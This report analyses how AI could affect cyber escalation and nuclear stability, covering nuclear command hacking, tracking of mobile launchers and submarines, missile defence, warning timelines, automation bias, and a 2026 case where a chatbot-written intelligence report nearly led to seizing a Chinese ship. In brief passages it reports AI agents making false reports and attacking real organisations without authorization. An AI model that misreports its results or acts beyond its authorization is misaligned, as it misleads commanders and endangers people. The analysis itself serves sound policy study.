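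Russia's cyber operations around Ukraine accompanied a war, and some of the damage spread to other countries. The attack on satellite modems at the start of the 2022 invasion also cut the remote connection to thousands of German wind turbines. NotPetya, an earlier attack, caused about $10 billion of damage by an American estimate, some of it to companies in NATO countries. No NATO member treated either attack as a reason to fight. Hacking also seems to have had little influence on the fighting in Ukraine. *Invisible Digital Front*, a 2019 study by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov of the war in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2016, found no clear effect of cyber attacks on battlefield events.

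Researchers disagree about whether hacking is harmless to stability when it draws no military retaliation. Joshua Rovner and Tyler Moore found that states suffer little blowback when their cyber operations become public. Buchanan (2017), in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, replies that foreign governments reacted strongly to the Snowden leaks. Talks on cooperation collapsed, and he points out in War on the Rocks that many states announced cyber units in imitation of the United States. These findings can both be true, because hacking may seldom start a crisis but still persuade rivals to build up their cyber forces. That would be good for crisis stability but bad for arms-race stability.

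*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that the effect of cyber operations depends on how close the rivals already are to war. In relatively peaceful times, hacking can ease tensions by giving an angry government a way to respond without killing people. When war seems imminent, hacking can instead make escalation likelier, because a surprise cyber attack works best before the other side has secured its networks. If so, twenty years of peacetime restraint are weak evidence of how states would behave in the last days before a war over Taiwan.

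### Could AI weaken this restraint?

AI could raise the risk of escalation by letting states hack more, even if no single operation became more provocative. Suppose that one cyber operation in 1,000 leads to a military response. States could then run 400 operations with about a 67 per cent chance of provoking no such response, so a clean record of that length would not be surprising. If AI let them run 4,000 similar operations, they could expect about four military responses, and the chance of none would fall to about 2 per cent.

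Speed is another problem, because an AI attack may take minutes while investigators still need weeks to find out who was behind it. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research organisation, describes how the United States discovered hackers in its military networks in February 1998, while it was preparing to bomb Iraq. A White House official later said the government had "assumed" Iraq was responsible, but the hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. AI may speed up such investigations too, but it also gives teenagers and criminals abilities whose use once suggested that a state was responsible.

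People still made the important decisions in the campaign that Anthropic described, and a government could keep that arrangement for its own operations. Competition discourages this, because a ten-minute human check matters little in a theft that takes hours but a lot when two AI systems are fighting for control of a network. The AI also made false reports in that campaign. If a similar report convinced a commander that his AI agents had disabled an enemy's air defences, he might order an attack that he would otherwise have avoided.

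An AI agent might also do something nobody ordered. During tests in 2026, AI agents from more than one developer attacked real organisations without authorization. If a US military agent did the same in a Chinese or Russian network, Washington would have to persuade its rival that the attack was an accident, and the rival would have good reason to doubt it. No such case between governments is publicly known. The risk would depend mainly on how much freedom armed forces give their agents, which they keep secret.

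### Why nuclear command is different

Gartzke and Lindsay are generally sceptical of warnings about cyberwar, but make an exception for hacking that targets nuclear command and control. Nuclear deterrence works best in the open. A state can show its missiles to a rival without making them much less dangerous, because the rival still cannot be sure of stopping them all. Cyber operations, however, depend on secrecy. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are "better used than threatened", and that the reverse is true of nuclear weapons.

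Suppose two nuclear powers are in a crisis, and the stronger has secretly cut the weaker's launch communications. The stronger state's leader now thinks he can safely stand firm. The weaker state's leader also stands firm, because he still believes his missiles work. He would probably look for a compromise if he knew the truth, but the stronger state cannot tell him because he would then repair the network. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. The attack weakens the victim without deterring him, and it makes war more likely because the two leaders disagree about who would win.

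They set out how a crisis might develop, depending on what the hackers achieved and what the victim knows.

| What the victim knows | Network is intact | Hackers are inside |
|---|---|---|
| Detects nothing | Deterrence holds | High risk of war |
| Detects an intrusion but cannot repair it | Rival can bluff, or victim may fire early | Rival can coerce, or victim may fire early |
| Detects an intrusion and repairs it | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

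Most writers on the subject worry that a state will discover an intrusion and fire its nuclear weapons before it loses them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but think that learning its forces have been weakened might instead persuade the state to compromise. They consider an undetected intrusion more dangerous, because a state that doesn't know about the intrusion has no reason to be careful.

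They expect the greatest danger between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, with the United States and China also at risk. The United States and Russia should be safer because each is good at defending its networks. This ranking is ten years old and rested partly on a low opinion of Chinese hackers' skills. Volt Typhoon hid in American networks for five years, which suggests that China may now be as likely to get into American networks as the United States is to get into Chinese ones.

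States have tried something similar before. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents on Canopy Wing, an American programme to block Soviet military communications just before an attack. One idea was to use computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay note that a plan like this could work only once, because the victim would restore its communications and learn how the attack had worked. It therefore made sense only together with a strike on the missiles, and a victim who discovered it would have good reason to expect one. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) describes the incentive in peacetime as more modest, because states also want to enter these networks for intelligence.

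Acton focuses on intrusions meant only for spying. Every nuclear power wants to know whether its rival is preparing to launch, and hacking may reveal this better than satellites, which cannot watch one place continuously. A rival that finds the spying software may mistake it for a weapon, because working out what malware does can take longer than a crisis allows. Even if the rival is sure that the software only spies, it knows that its defences failed and might reasonably fear that the other side has learned where its mobile missiles are.

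Such mistakes are more likely when nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same systems, a problem known as entanglement. The United States uses some of the same satellites and communications for both, and China and Russia may do so too. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) list early-warning radars and satellites among the shared systems that conventional weapons, and perhaps cyber weapons, could threaten. A Russian operation meant to blind American conventional forces could spread to a network that also warns of nuclear attack. *Escalation through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) calls one possible result "misinterpreted warning", in which Washington might conclude that Moscow was trying to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear strike, even though the United States does not fear losing its whole arsenal.

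Fear of cyber attack can also change how states control their nuclear weapons in peacetime. A government that thinks hackers could block a launch order might let lower-ranking officers fire without one, or remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use. Either step would make retaliation more certain but also increase the risk of an accident.

AI's effect on attacks against nuclear command networks is hard to judge because the public tests do not cover anything like them. These networks are probably among the best protected in the world, and Irregular's results suggest that AI still struggles with well-protected targets. But many of them contain old equipment that is difficult to patch. Acton doubts that hackers could permanently shut down a rival's command system, since a state with enough time could find other ways to order a launch. He thinks they could at most delay the order,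 though even a delay could help an attacker who was ready to destroy missiles in the meantime.

AI could make escalation likelier even if it is never used to break into a nuclear network. A good cyber attack may leave no trace, so a state that believes its rival has excellent hackers could conclude that it is under attack without any evidence. It might also blame hackers when an old component fails. Chinese analysts already worry that their nuclear command system is vulnerable, according to Acton, while Russian experts disagree about whether theirs is. Each announcement that an American model has new capabilities gives both groups another reason to suspect that their systems have been compromised.

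### Tests and records that would help

Tests against networks with active defenders, which AISI is now building, would provide the most useful evidence on the balance between attack and defence. Researchers could also track how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its patch is published, and how long system owners take to install the patch. If attackers are speeding up more than owners are, AI is helping attackers more than defenders, at least for now.

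To test whether AI makes escalation likelier, researchers would have to extend the incident datasets past 2020 and record whether AI carried out most of each operation, how much damage the operation did and whether the rivals were already in a crisis. A larger number of AI-run operations with no military response would be reassuring. A few cases that nearly escalated would be more informative, but governments seldom publish those.

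Nuclear command is the hardest case to study because there is no public record of intrusions to count. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on wargames, acknowledges that existing research cannot yet show which paths from cyber technology to nuclear instability are the most likely. Archives could help by showing whether leaders in past crises blamed enemies for ordinary communications faults. Governments could also state who may authorize an operation against another country's nuclear command, as Acton recommends alongside a possible agreement to ban such operations. If each operation needed a president's approval, a rival that found malware in its missile network would know that it was not the work of an officer acting alone, but would still have to work out why the president had approved it.

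## Could AI expose nuclear forces to a first strike?

Hackers could probably only delay a nuclear launch order, so an attacker who wanted to escape retaliation would also have to destroy the missiles or shoot them down in flight. States protect their missiles by hardening silos, moving launchers on land and hiding submarines at sea. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is weakening this protection. More accurate weapons have made hardening less effective, as Lieber explains in a summary of the work, and better remote sensing has made concealment harder. AI mainly affects concealment, because it could help analyse the data from satellites and listening posts, which already collect more than people can examine.

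### Silos

A silo stays where it is and satellites can photograph it, so an attacker needs no AI to find one. Concrete and steel protect the missile inside, and an attacker overcomes them mainly with accuracy. The chance that one warhead destroys a silo is roughly:

P = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²)

Here *r* is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo, and *c* is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. If both are 200 metres, P is 50 per cent. Halving *c* to 100 metres raises P to 94 per cent. Doubling *r* would have the same effect but would require a warhead eight times as powerful, because *r* grows only with the cube root of explosive power.

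Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads that produce little fallout. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) estimates that a strike with such warheads might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make a leader more willing to order it.

Having many silos still gives a country some protection. China has built about 320 in its northern deserts, according to Stanciuc, though it may have filled only some of them. If the United States aimed two warheads at each, it would use 640, more than a third of those it has deployed, and many could hit empty silos. AI might help an attacker work out which silos are loaded by analysing lorry traffic and maintenance visits.

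A state with missiles in silos can also launch them on warning. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, which would leave little time to rule out a false alarm.

### Finding a launcher and keeping it in sight

China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks. Crews hide the trucks under netting and bridges and in tunnels, and can move them at night or under cloud. In 1991 American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and a later American survey could not confirm that the aircraft had destroyed any.

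AI is well suited to part of this search. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them. The software could then search satellite images much faster than people can, and combine what it finds with intercepted radio signals.

Launchers are hard to recognise because there are so many other trucks. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million large trucks. Software that spots 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags one truck in 1,000 would list 99 launchers and about 1,000 trucks. Aiming two warheads at each vehicle on the list would take about 2,200 warheads, more than the United States has deployed. Checking the list with a second sensor that was just as good and made unrelated mistakes would leave about 98 launchers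 and one truck.

Analysts care about sensor fusion, which combines data from different instruments, but a good decoy can fool two sensors at once. The attacker also has to decide which sightings belong to the same vehicle. Ten similar trucks seen on three satellite passes can be matched up in about 13 trillion ways. According to James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Edward Geist of RAND argues that fusing enough data for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim. Software can often find a good match without trying every possibility, although a good match may not be good enough for an attacker who must hit every target.

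After finding a launcher, the attacker has to track it until a weapon arrives. A truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need about 44 to cover that area. If the last sighting was only six minutes old, two would be enough. Roads and hills limit where a truck can go, so the real numbers would be lower, but halving the delay still cuts the area to a quarter, and doubling the truck's speed makes it four times as large.

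Radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness, but the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) notes that one radar mode detects only moving targets and another has a narrow field of view. It also says that studies often overestimate these sensors. The first mode may miss a launcher that has stopped, and the second may be pointing elsewhere.

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, the Chinese arms-control specialist Li (2007) examined whether a proposed American network of radar satellites could follow China's DF-31 launchers. He doubted that it could track them persistently if their crews took fairly simple countermeasures. He also concluded that the launchers might not survive a nuclear attack, because the United States had so many warheads. The study is nearly 20 years old, so his doubts about tracking need testing against modern satellites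 and software.

Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, thinks those searching for nuclear forces already have an advantage over those hiding them. He says AI, combined with drones, hacked phones and sensors in space, can now track and destroy moving targets that armed forces could not reliably follow until recently. His example is a car insurer's phone app that can tell from driving habits whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. This shows how much a pattern of movement can reveal, but the driver agreed to install the app and the insurer can check its guesses against later claims, while missile crews can leave their phones at home.

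A country has many cheap ways to hide its mobile launchers. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, describes several from a paper by Thomas MacDonald, a specialist in remote sensing. The country can hang netting over long stretches of road, so that a satellite cannot tell which part hides a launcher, or build decoys that look and move like the real thing. During a war, it could also jam or destroy satellites and move its launchers while the attacker could not see them. None of these methods requires AI as good as the attacker's.

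### Why 99 per cent may not be enough

An attacker has to destroy almost every launcher at nearly the same moment. The table shows what would happen to a force of 100 launchers if each had the same chance of being destroyed and the outcomes were independent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors | Chance that none survive | Chance that five or fewer survive |
|---|---|---|---|
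| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 6% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 62% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | Almost 100% |

For a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers, the attacker would need a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one. The attacker must find, identify, track and hit each launcher. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys a given launcher only 96 per cent of the time. Four launchers then survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 2 per cent.

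Real outcomes would not be independent, because the same satellites and software would look for every launcher. For example, an attacker's system might normally have a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, but with a one-in-ten risk that the enemy has a new kind of camouflage that cuts the chance to 50 per cent for all of them. The average chance is then about 95 per cent, as in the second row of the table. The chance that no launchers survive is 81 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent if the outcomes were independent, but there is also a 10 per cent chance that about 50 survive.

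Failures that share a cause can therefore make complete success much more likely than the simple calculation suggests, but they can also make complete disaster more likely. The attacker would not know how large that risk was, because it could not rehearse the whole attack. AI might make simulations more detailed, but they would still rest on guesses about what the enemy had hidden.

### Submarines

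Missile submarines are the hardest targets to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but modern ones make very little noise compared with the ocean around them. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided, apparently without detecting each other beforehand.

AI might find a submarine by combining several faint traces, including its sound, the small disturbance that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the wake it can leave on the surface, which radar satellites sometimes detect. Pimpale also proposes satellites that shine lasers into the water, which he says could find even a stationary submarine as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. This would be difficult because very little of the light would return. Even in very clear water, where 97 per cent of light gets through each metre, only about five millionths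 would survive the 400-metre round trip, and the hull would reduce that further by reflecting only part of the light that reached it.

Pimpale accepts that satellites would detect submarines only briefly and that underwater drones would have to track them continuously. Today's drones have limited endurance and cannot communicate over long distances without revealing their position. If each drone could hear a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away, covering 50 million square kilometres of open ocean would take about 160,000 drones, and covering the South China Sea would take about 11,000.

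A submarine's safety therefore depends heavily on where it can go. American submarines reach the open ocean directly from two coasts, while Russian and Chinese ones generally stay closer to home, where their own forces can protect them. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy often succeeded in tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Green which suggests that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The United States could never have destroyed the whole Soviet nuclear force, but the case shows that a country may not know how exposed it is.

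Cote (2019), in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, notes that critics of a new class of American missile submarines, expected to cost about $128 billion, ask whether better sensors will make such submarines too easy to find. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, examined Chinese, Russian and American submarines and found that new sensors and drones can protect them as well as threaten them. A navy can use its own sensors to detect forces hunting its submarines near its coast, or mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least another 20 years. If the open ocean became unsafe, a country could move its submarines to large lakes, an idea Fearon credits to his colleague Andrew Lim.

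A first strike that missed even one submarine would also leave the attacker open to devastating retaliation. Winter-Levy says a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The 14 American submarines carry an estimated 970 in total, or about 70 each on average, which would still be enough to destroy a country's largest cities.

### Golden Dome and the missiles that survive

A missile defence used after a first strike only has to stop the missiles that the strike missed. If a strike had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, about ten would survive. If each survivor fired one warhead and the defence stopped 80 per cent of them, two would get through on average, compared with 20 if all 100 launchers had survived. The chance that none got through would be 13 per cent, up from 0.003 per cent without the defence. If the strike had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher,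 the chance that no warhead got through the same defence would be 82 per cent.

*Moving U.S. Tracking Sensors to Space* (Lambakis, 2024) describes the current American homeland defence as protection against North Korea's long-range missiles. Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, is much more ambitious and would include interceptors in orbit. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of them, in an updated version of Brilliant Pebbles. He says the United States abandoned that 1980s plan because of its cost.

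Missile defence from orbit is expensive partly because most of the interceptors are out of reach of any given launch site at any moment. If 2 per cent were within reach, firing two at each of ten missiles would require 1,000 in orbit. Doing the same against 100 missiles launched together from the same area would require 10,000. Winter-Levy says the United States is talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's, though the cost depends heavily on what it builds.

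AI could help a defence predict a missile's path and tell real warheads from decoys. But the software would have to learn from data on decoys, and rivals have strong reasons to hide their decoys or stage misleading tests. Rivals could also overwhelm the defence with more missiles, or use hypersonic weapons that change course unpredictably. Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely than a perfect first strike. If a country did build one, he adds, a rival might smuggle nuclear devices into that country instead.

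### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

Pimpale thinks the high cost of countering nuclear forces has protected them more than physical limits have. He predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for a country with a large AI lead, even without progress in robotics. That country could then build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than its rival could respond.

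His evidence comes partly from the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. AI might do most of this work. But making and launching the rockets accounted for the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. Even if everything else became free, this cost would have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths to cut the total to a tenth. Pimpale expects production and launch costs to fall because they include office work and expensive components. A device for determining which way a satellite is pointing, for example, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

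He also gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. AI then reverses the balance by cutting the interceptor's cost to $100,000. This is a hundredfold cut, but he forecasts only a tenfold one, which supports a weaker claim. After a tenfold cut, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and the attacker could still win the competition by using cheap decoys.

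Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on whether AI improves an attacker's forces faster than its rival can adapt. They expect rivals will usually keep up, because many countermeasures are simple and governments treat the survival of their nuclear forces as a top priority. But they worry that a rival could be temporarily vulnerable before it adapts. It could see thousands of new satellites or interceptors going up and would have years to respond, but it might not notice if American intelligence agencies suddenly became much better at analysing data they already had. A software breakthrough could therefore be more dangerous than a huge construction programme, at least while it stayed secret.

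### How many survivors are enough?

Nuclear deterrence experts disagree about whether a nearly perfect first strike would benefit the attacker. In the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, destroying 90 per cent of a rival's weapons achieves little because the other 10 per cent could still devastate the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. They also think a country's threats are more believable if it can reduce its losses.

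The dispute is more about politics than technology, because it depends on how many cities a leader would risk, which no sensor can measure. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic view that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. North Korea's experience supports this view, since, as Fearon points out, having thousands more warheads has given the United States no noticeable ability to make North Korea disarm.

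A leader would also have to trust the technology. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president could not test the claim, and acting on it would mean firing hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for a few years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is still unlikely, and is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire.

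### Fear without the capability

The danger Fearon describes can arise even if no state has a working first-strike capability. Cautious planners will prepare for a capability that may not exist, because a government that underestimates its rival's secret systems could lose its deterrent, while one that overestimates them wastes money on extra missiles. Horowitz (2026) also argues that the risks states take with AI in the nuclear field depend on their beliefs about the technology as well as its actual progress.

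A country with 100 launchers might want at least 20 to survive an attack. If its leaders think a first strike would destroy half of them, they expect to have 50 left and can wait until an attack has landed before responding. If they come to think it would destroy 95 per cent, they expect to have only five left. They then have reason to build 300 more launchers, or to fire the ones they have on the first warning. Their belief would have this effect even if the true figure were still 50 per cent.

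Chinese military writers already express such fears, based partly on American research. Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its ability to attack nuclear forces and avoid reducing its arsenal. Both their evidence that China's forces are exposed and their advice to exploit that exposure give Chinese planners reason to want more missiles.

Many of the countermeasures create their own risks. Launchers that drive faster are more likely to crash, and protecting submarines can worsen relations with neighbouring countries. China needs large conventional forces to guard its submarines in coastal waters, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018), and other countries may see these forces as an attempt to dominate the South China Sea.

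More launchers with one warhead each, or better decoys, would do less harm to crisis stability than launch on warning because they make it safer to wait. They could still worsen the arms race if the United States responded with more warheads and sensors. Launch on warning is cheaper and quicker to adopt, so leaders who suddenly feel vulnerable may choose it even though it is more dangerous.

### What would settle the question

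In the most useful test, one team would drive launcher-sized trucks and decoys around a large area for several weeks while another tried to follow every launcher with satellites and AI. The important figures would be how many launchers the searching team could locate at the same moment, how long it lost sight of each one and how many decoys it mistook for launchers. Finding 95 per cent of the launchers on an average day would prove little. The hiding team should also be free to change its methods, as a real enemy would.

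Navies could run a similar test by checking how often wake-detecting satellites find their own submarines at different depths, speeds and sea conditions. They may already have done so, but they have little reason to publish the results, because rivals could use either a success or a failure to decide whether to adapt. The lack of public evidence for a breakthrough is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has made one.

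Costs are easier to observe. If AI begins to make satellites and interceptors much cheaper while missiles and decoys stay at the same price, Pimpale's forecast will look more plausible. If all of them become cheaper together, the attacker gains much less. Prices in defence contracts over the next few years should indicate which is happening, well before anyone could build a complete system.

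## Does AI in warning and command leave leaders less time?

Launch on warning leaves a leader only minutes to decide whether an attack is real. AI could add a few minutes by helping staff check the warning faster, but that gain may be lost if rivals also speed up. The extra time is also of little use if staff trust a machine they cannot check.

### From sensor to launch order

The table shows the timeline of an American alert from detection to launch. The real times are secret, so these are round figures consistent with former officials' accounts. The first two rows draw on *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), a commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

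| Step | Minutes | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of rising rockets | 1 | Could compare the heat with past launches and spot a faulty sensor |
| Officers combine sensor data and judge whether an attack is under way | 3 | Software to merge data and discard false tracks is in development |
| Commanders brief the president on his options | 4 | The Pentagon uses AI in planning conventional operations; no nuclear use is public |
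| The president decides | Whatever is left | No known use |
| The order reaches the crews and the missiles leave | 5 | Helps protect the networks against hackers |

In responding to a missile attack, everything except the president's decision takes 13 minutes. A missile from Russia needs about 30 minutes to reach the American Midwest, which leaves the president 17 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine closer to the coast might need 15, which leaves him 2. If AI saved two minutes on judging the attack and two on the briefing, his time would rise by about a quarter, to 21 minutes, for the missile from Russia and would triple, to 6 minutes, for the one from the submarine.

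Ground radars can confirm what the satellites report, but they cannot see a distant missile until it rises above the horizon, perhaps ten minutes after launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response, and that hypersonic weapons cut this to under ten minutes. Hypersonic weapons can steer around sensors, so radars see them later than ballistic missiles, though they are not much faster. Satellites can still see the hot rockets that launch them, so a country with good satellites loses more confirmation time than initial warning time. China, whose early-warning system is unfinished, is in a worse position.

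### Would anyone let a machine decide?

As far as outsiders know, no nuclear-armed state has given a machine the authority to launch. AI Frontiers argues that none will, mainly because leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not give away the most important decision of their lives. An enemy could also fool launch software with false data, and the software would have no past nuclear war to learn from. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI projects found none on nuclear decisions, although secret projects would not appear among them.

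The commentary adds that armed forces have little need for AI here, because nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. This is true of cities and silos, but not of the mobile launchers that an attacker would have to find in a first strike.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that AI in the nuclear chain of command is "clearly taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other uses of AI. The department is still doing some nuclear work, such as protecting command networks from hackers, but it is concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work.

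AI can still affect a nuclear decision through intelligence analysis. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams, a director at the American organisation, points out that this analysis shapes how leaders interpret a warning and an adversary's intentions. It is unclear what human control means if the person in control relies on an AI-written assessment or has too little time to do without one. An AI Frontiers article takes a largely similar view. According to its title, humans might start a nuclear war, and the article lists miscalculation and shorter decision times among the ways AI makes that more likely.

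### What AI could catch

In June 1980 a faulty chip made screens at American command posts show Soviet missiles that did not exist, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines before officers confirmed that the satellites and radars had detected no missiles. Software that detects unusual patterns in the data might have found the fault sooner. Agahi considers such software especially useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

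She describes other uses. In 2024 the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for a system to find connections that analysts might miss between satellite, radar and intelligence data. If these systems work, officers would spend less time on false tracks.

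Software can recognise a missile more easily than an attack, because it can learn what a rocket looks like from thousands of test flights and space launches but has no examples of a nuclear attack on a nuclear power. Agahi notes that the system may also lack the political and military context. A single missile rising from a known test site during a quiet week is probably a test, but the same launch in the second week of a war might be something else.

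### The same alarm in peace and in a crisis

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. In peacetime the chance of an attack on any given day might be one in a million. Over 100 million such days, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms. About 99 in 1,100 alarms, or 9 per cent, would therefore be real.

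Now suppose a crisis has raised the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000. Out of 100 million days like that, the system would detect 99,000 attacks and still give about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would now mean a real attack 99 per cent of the time. The general formula is:

P = 0.99p / (0.99p + f(1 − p))

Here *p* is the chance of an attack that day, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *P* is the chance that an alarm is real.

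The system works equally well in both cases. Officers are right to take its alarms more seriously in a crisis, but this also makes them far more likely to act on a false alarm. The result also depends on the leader's estimate of *p*. If he thinks the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 when it is really one in a million, an alarm will make him 99 per cent sure that an attack is under way when the true probability is 9 per cent.

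A false alarm on one day in 100,000 is about one every 274 years, far fewer than in the historical record. In October 1980 the American senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported about 150 serious false alarms in 18 months. Officers dismissed nearly all of them, but four led forces to raise their alert level. The false-alarm rate, *f*, could also rise in a crisis, when rivals move missiles and hack each other's networks, and software trained on peacetime data receives inputs unlike any in that data. If *f* rose to one in 1,000, a crisis alarm would have only a 50 per cent chance of being real, but an officer who still trusted the peacetime rate would put the chance at 99 per cent.

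A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose the satellites raise an alarm but an equally good radar, which should have detected the missiles by then, detects nothing. The chance of a real attack falls from 9 per cent to 0.1 per cent in the peacetime example, and from 99 per cent to 50 per cent in the crisis. Software that merges both sensors into one threat score could hide this disagreement from the officers. If the same software also interprets the data from both, one flaw could cause the same error in both readings.

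### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. US-Soviet relations were very bad, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at a warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and the radars did not confirm the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rockets.

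Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have caught the mistake without him, so the evidence does not establish the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war. The case supports both sides of the argument about AI. Software trained on enough examples of sunlit clouds would probably have recognised these, and Petrov would not have had to guess. But the system's designers had not foreseen the problem, so they might not have trained AI to recognise it. Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm came from his idea of what an American attack would look like, which was not in the sensor data.

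### When staff stop checking

Petrov doubted his system partly because it was new. An officer whose AI had been right for ten years would have less reason to doubt it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can cancel out the benefit of a better machine.

Suppose an old system passes 100 false alarms to an officer, who examines each one and catches nine in ten, so ten reach the leader. A new AI system passes on only 40, but the officer trusts it and examines only half of them. He misses two of the 20 he examines, and the 20 he does not examine all get through, so 22 reach the leader. That is more than twice as many as before, even though the new system passes on 60% fewer false alarms.

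Agahi sees a warning in the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people. The strike is weaker evidence than it looks, because accounts of its cause differ. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and people familiar with the campaign said that people were responsible. Later reports said that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. Both accounts could be true if people failed to update the data and the platform then used it.

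Evidence on how the Pentagon supervises its AI is firmer, though it does not concern nuclear systems. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor theirs continuously once in use. The office that teaches the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The ten projects are too few to represent the rest, but some of them choose targets or process surveillance data.

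### The false report about a Chinese ship

The closest known case of an AI error leading towards a clash between nuclear powers comes from the war with Iran. In spring 2026, an intelligence report warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, then discovered that the report was wrong. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September 2026 (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

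An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Commanders are used to trusting reports in that format, and nothing in this one suggested that the finding was a chatbot's guess. Officials found the mistake only when they looked more closely just before the operation.

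All the sources are anonymous, and some parts of the story are better supported than others. Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026) sets out which sources confirmed which parts.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources |
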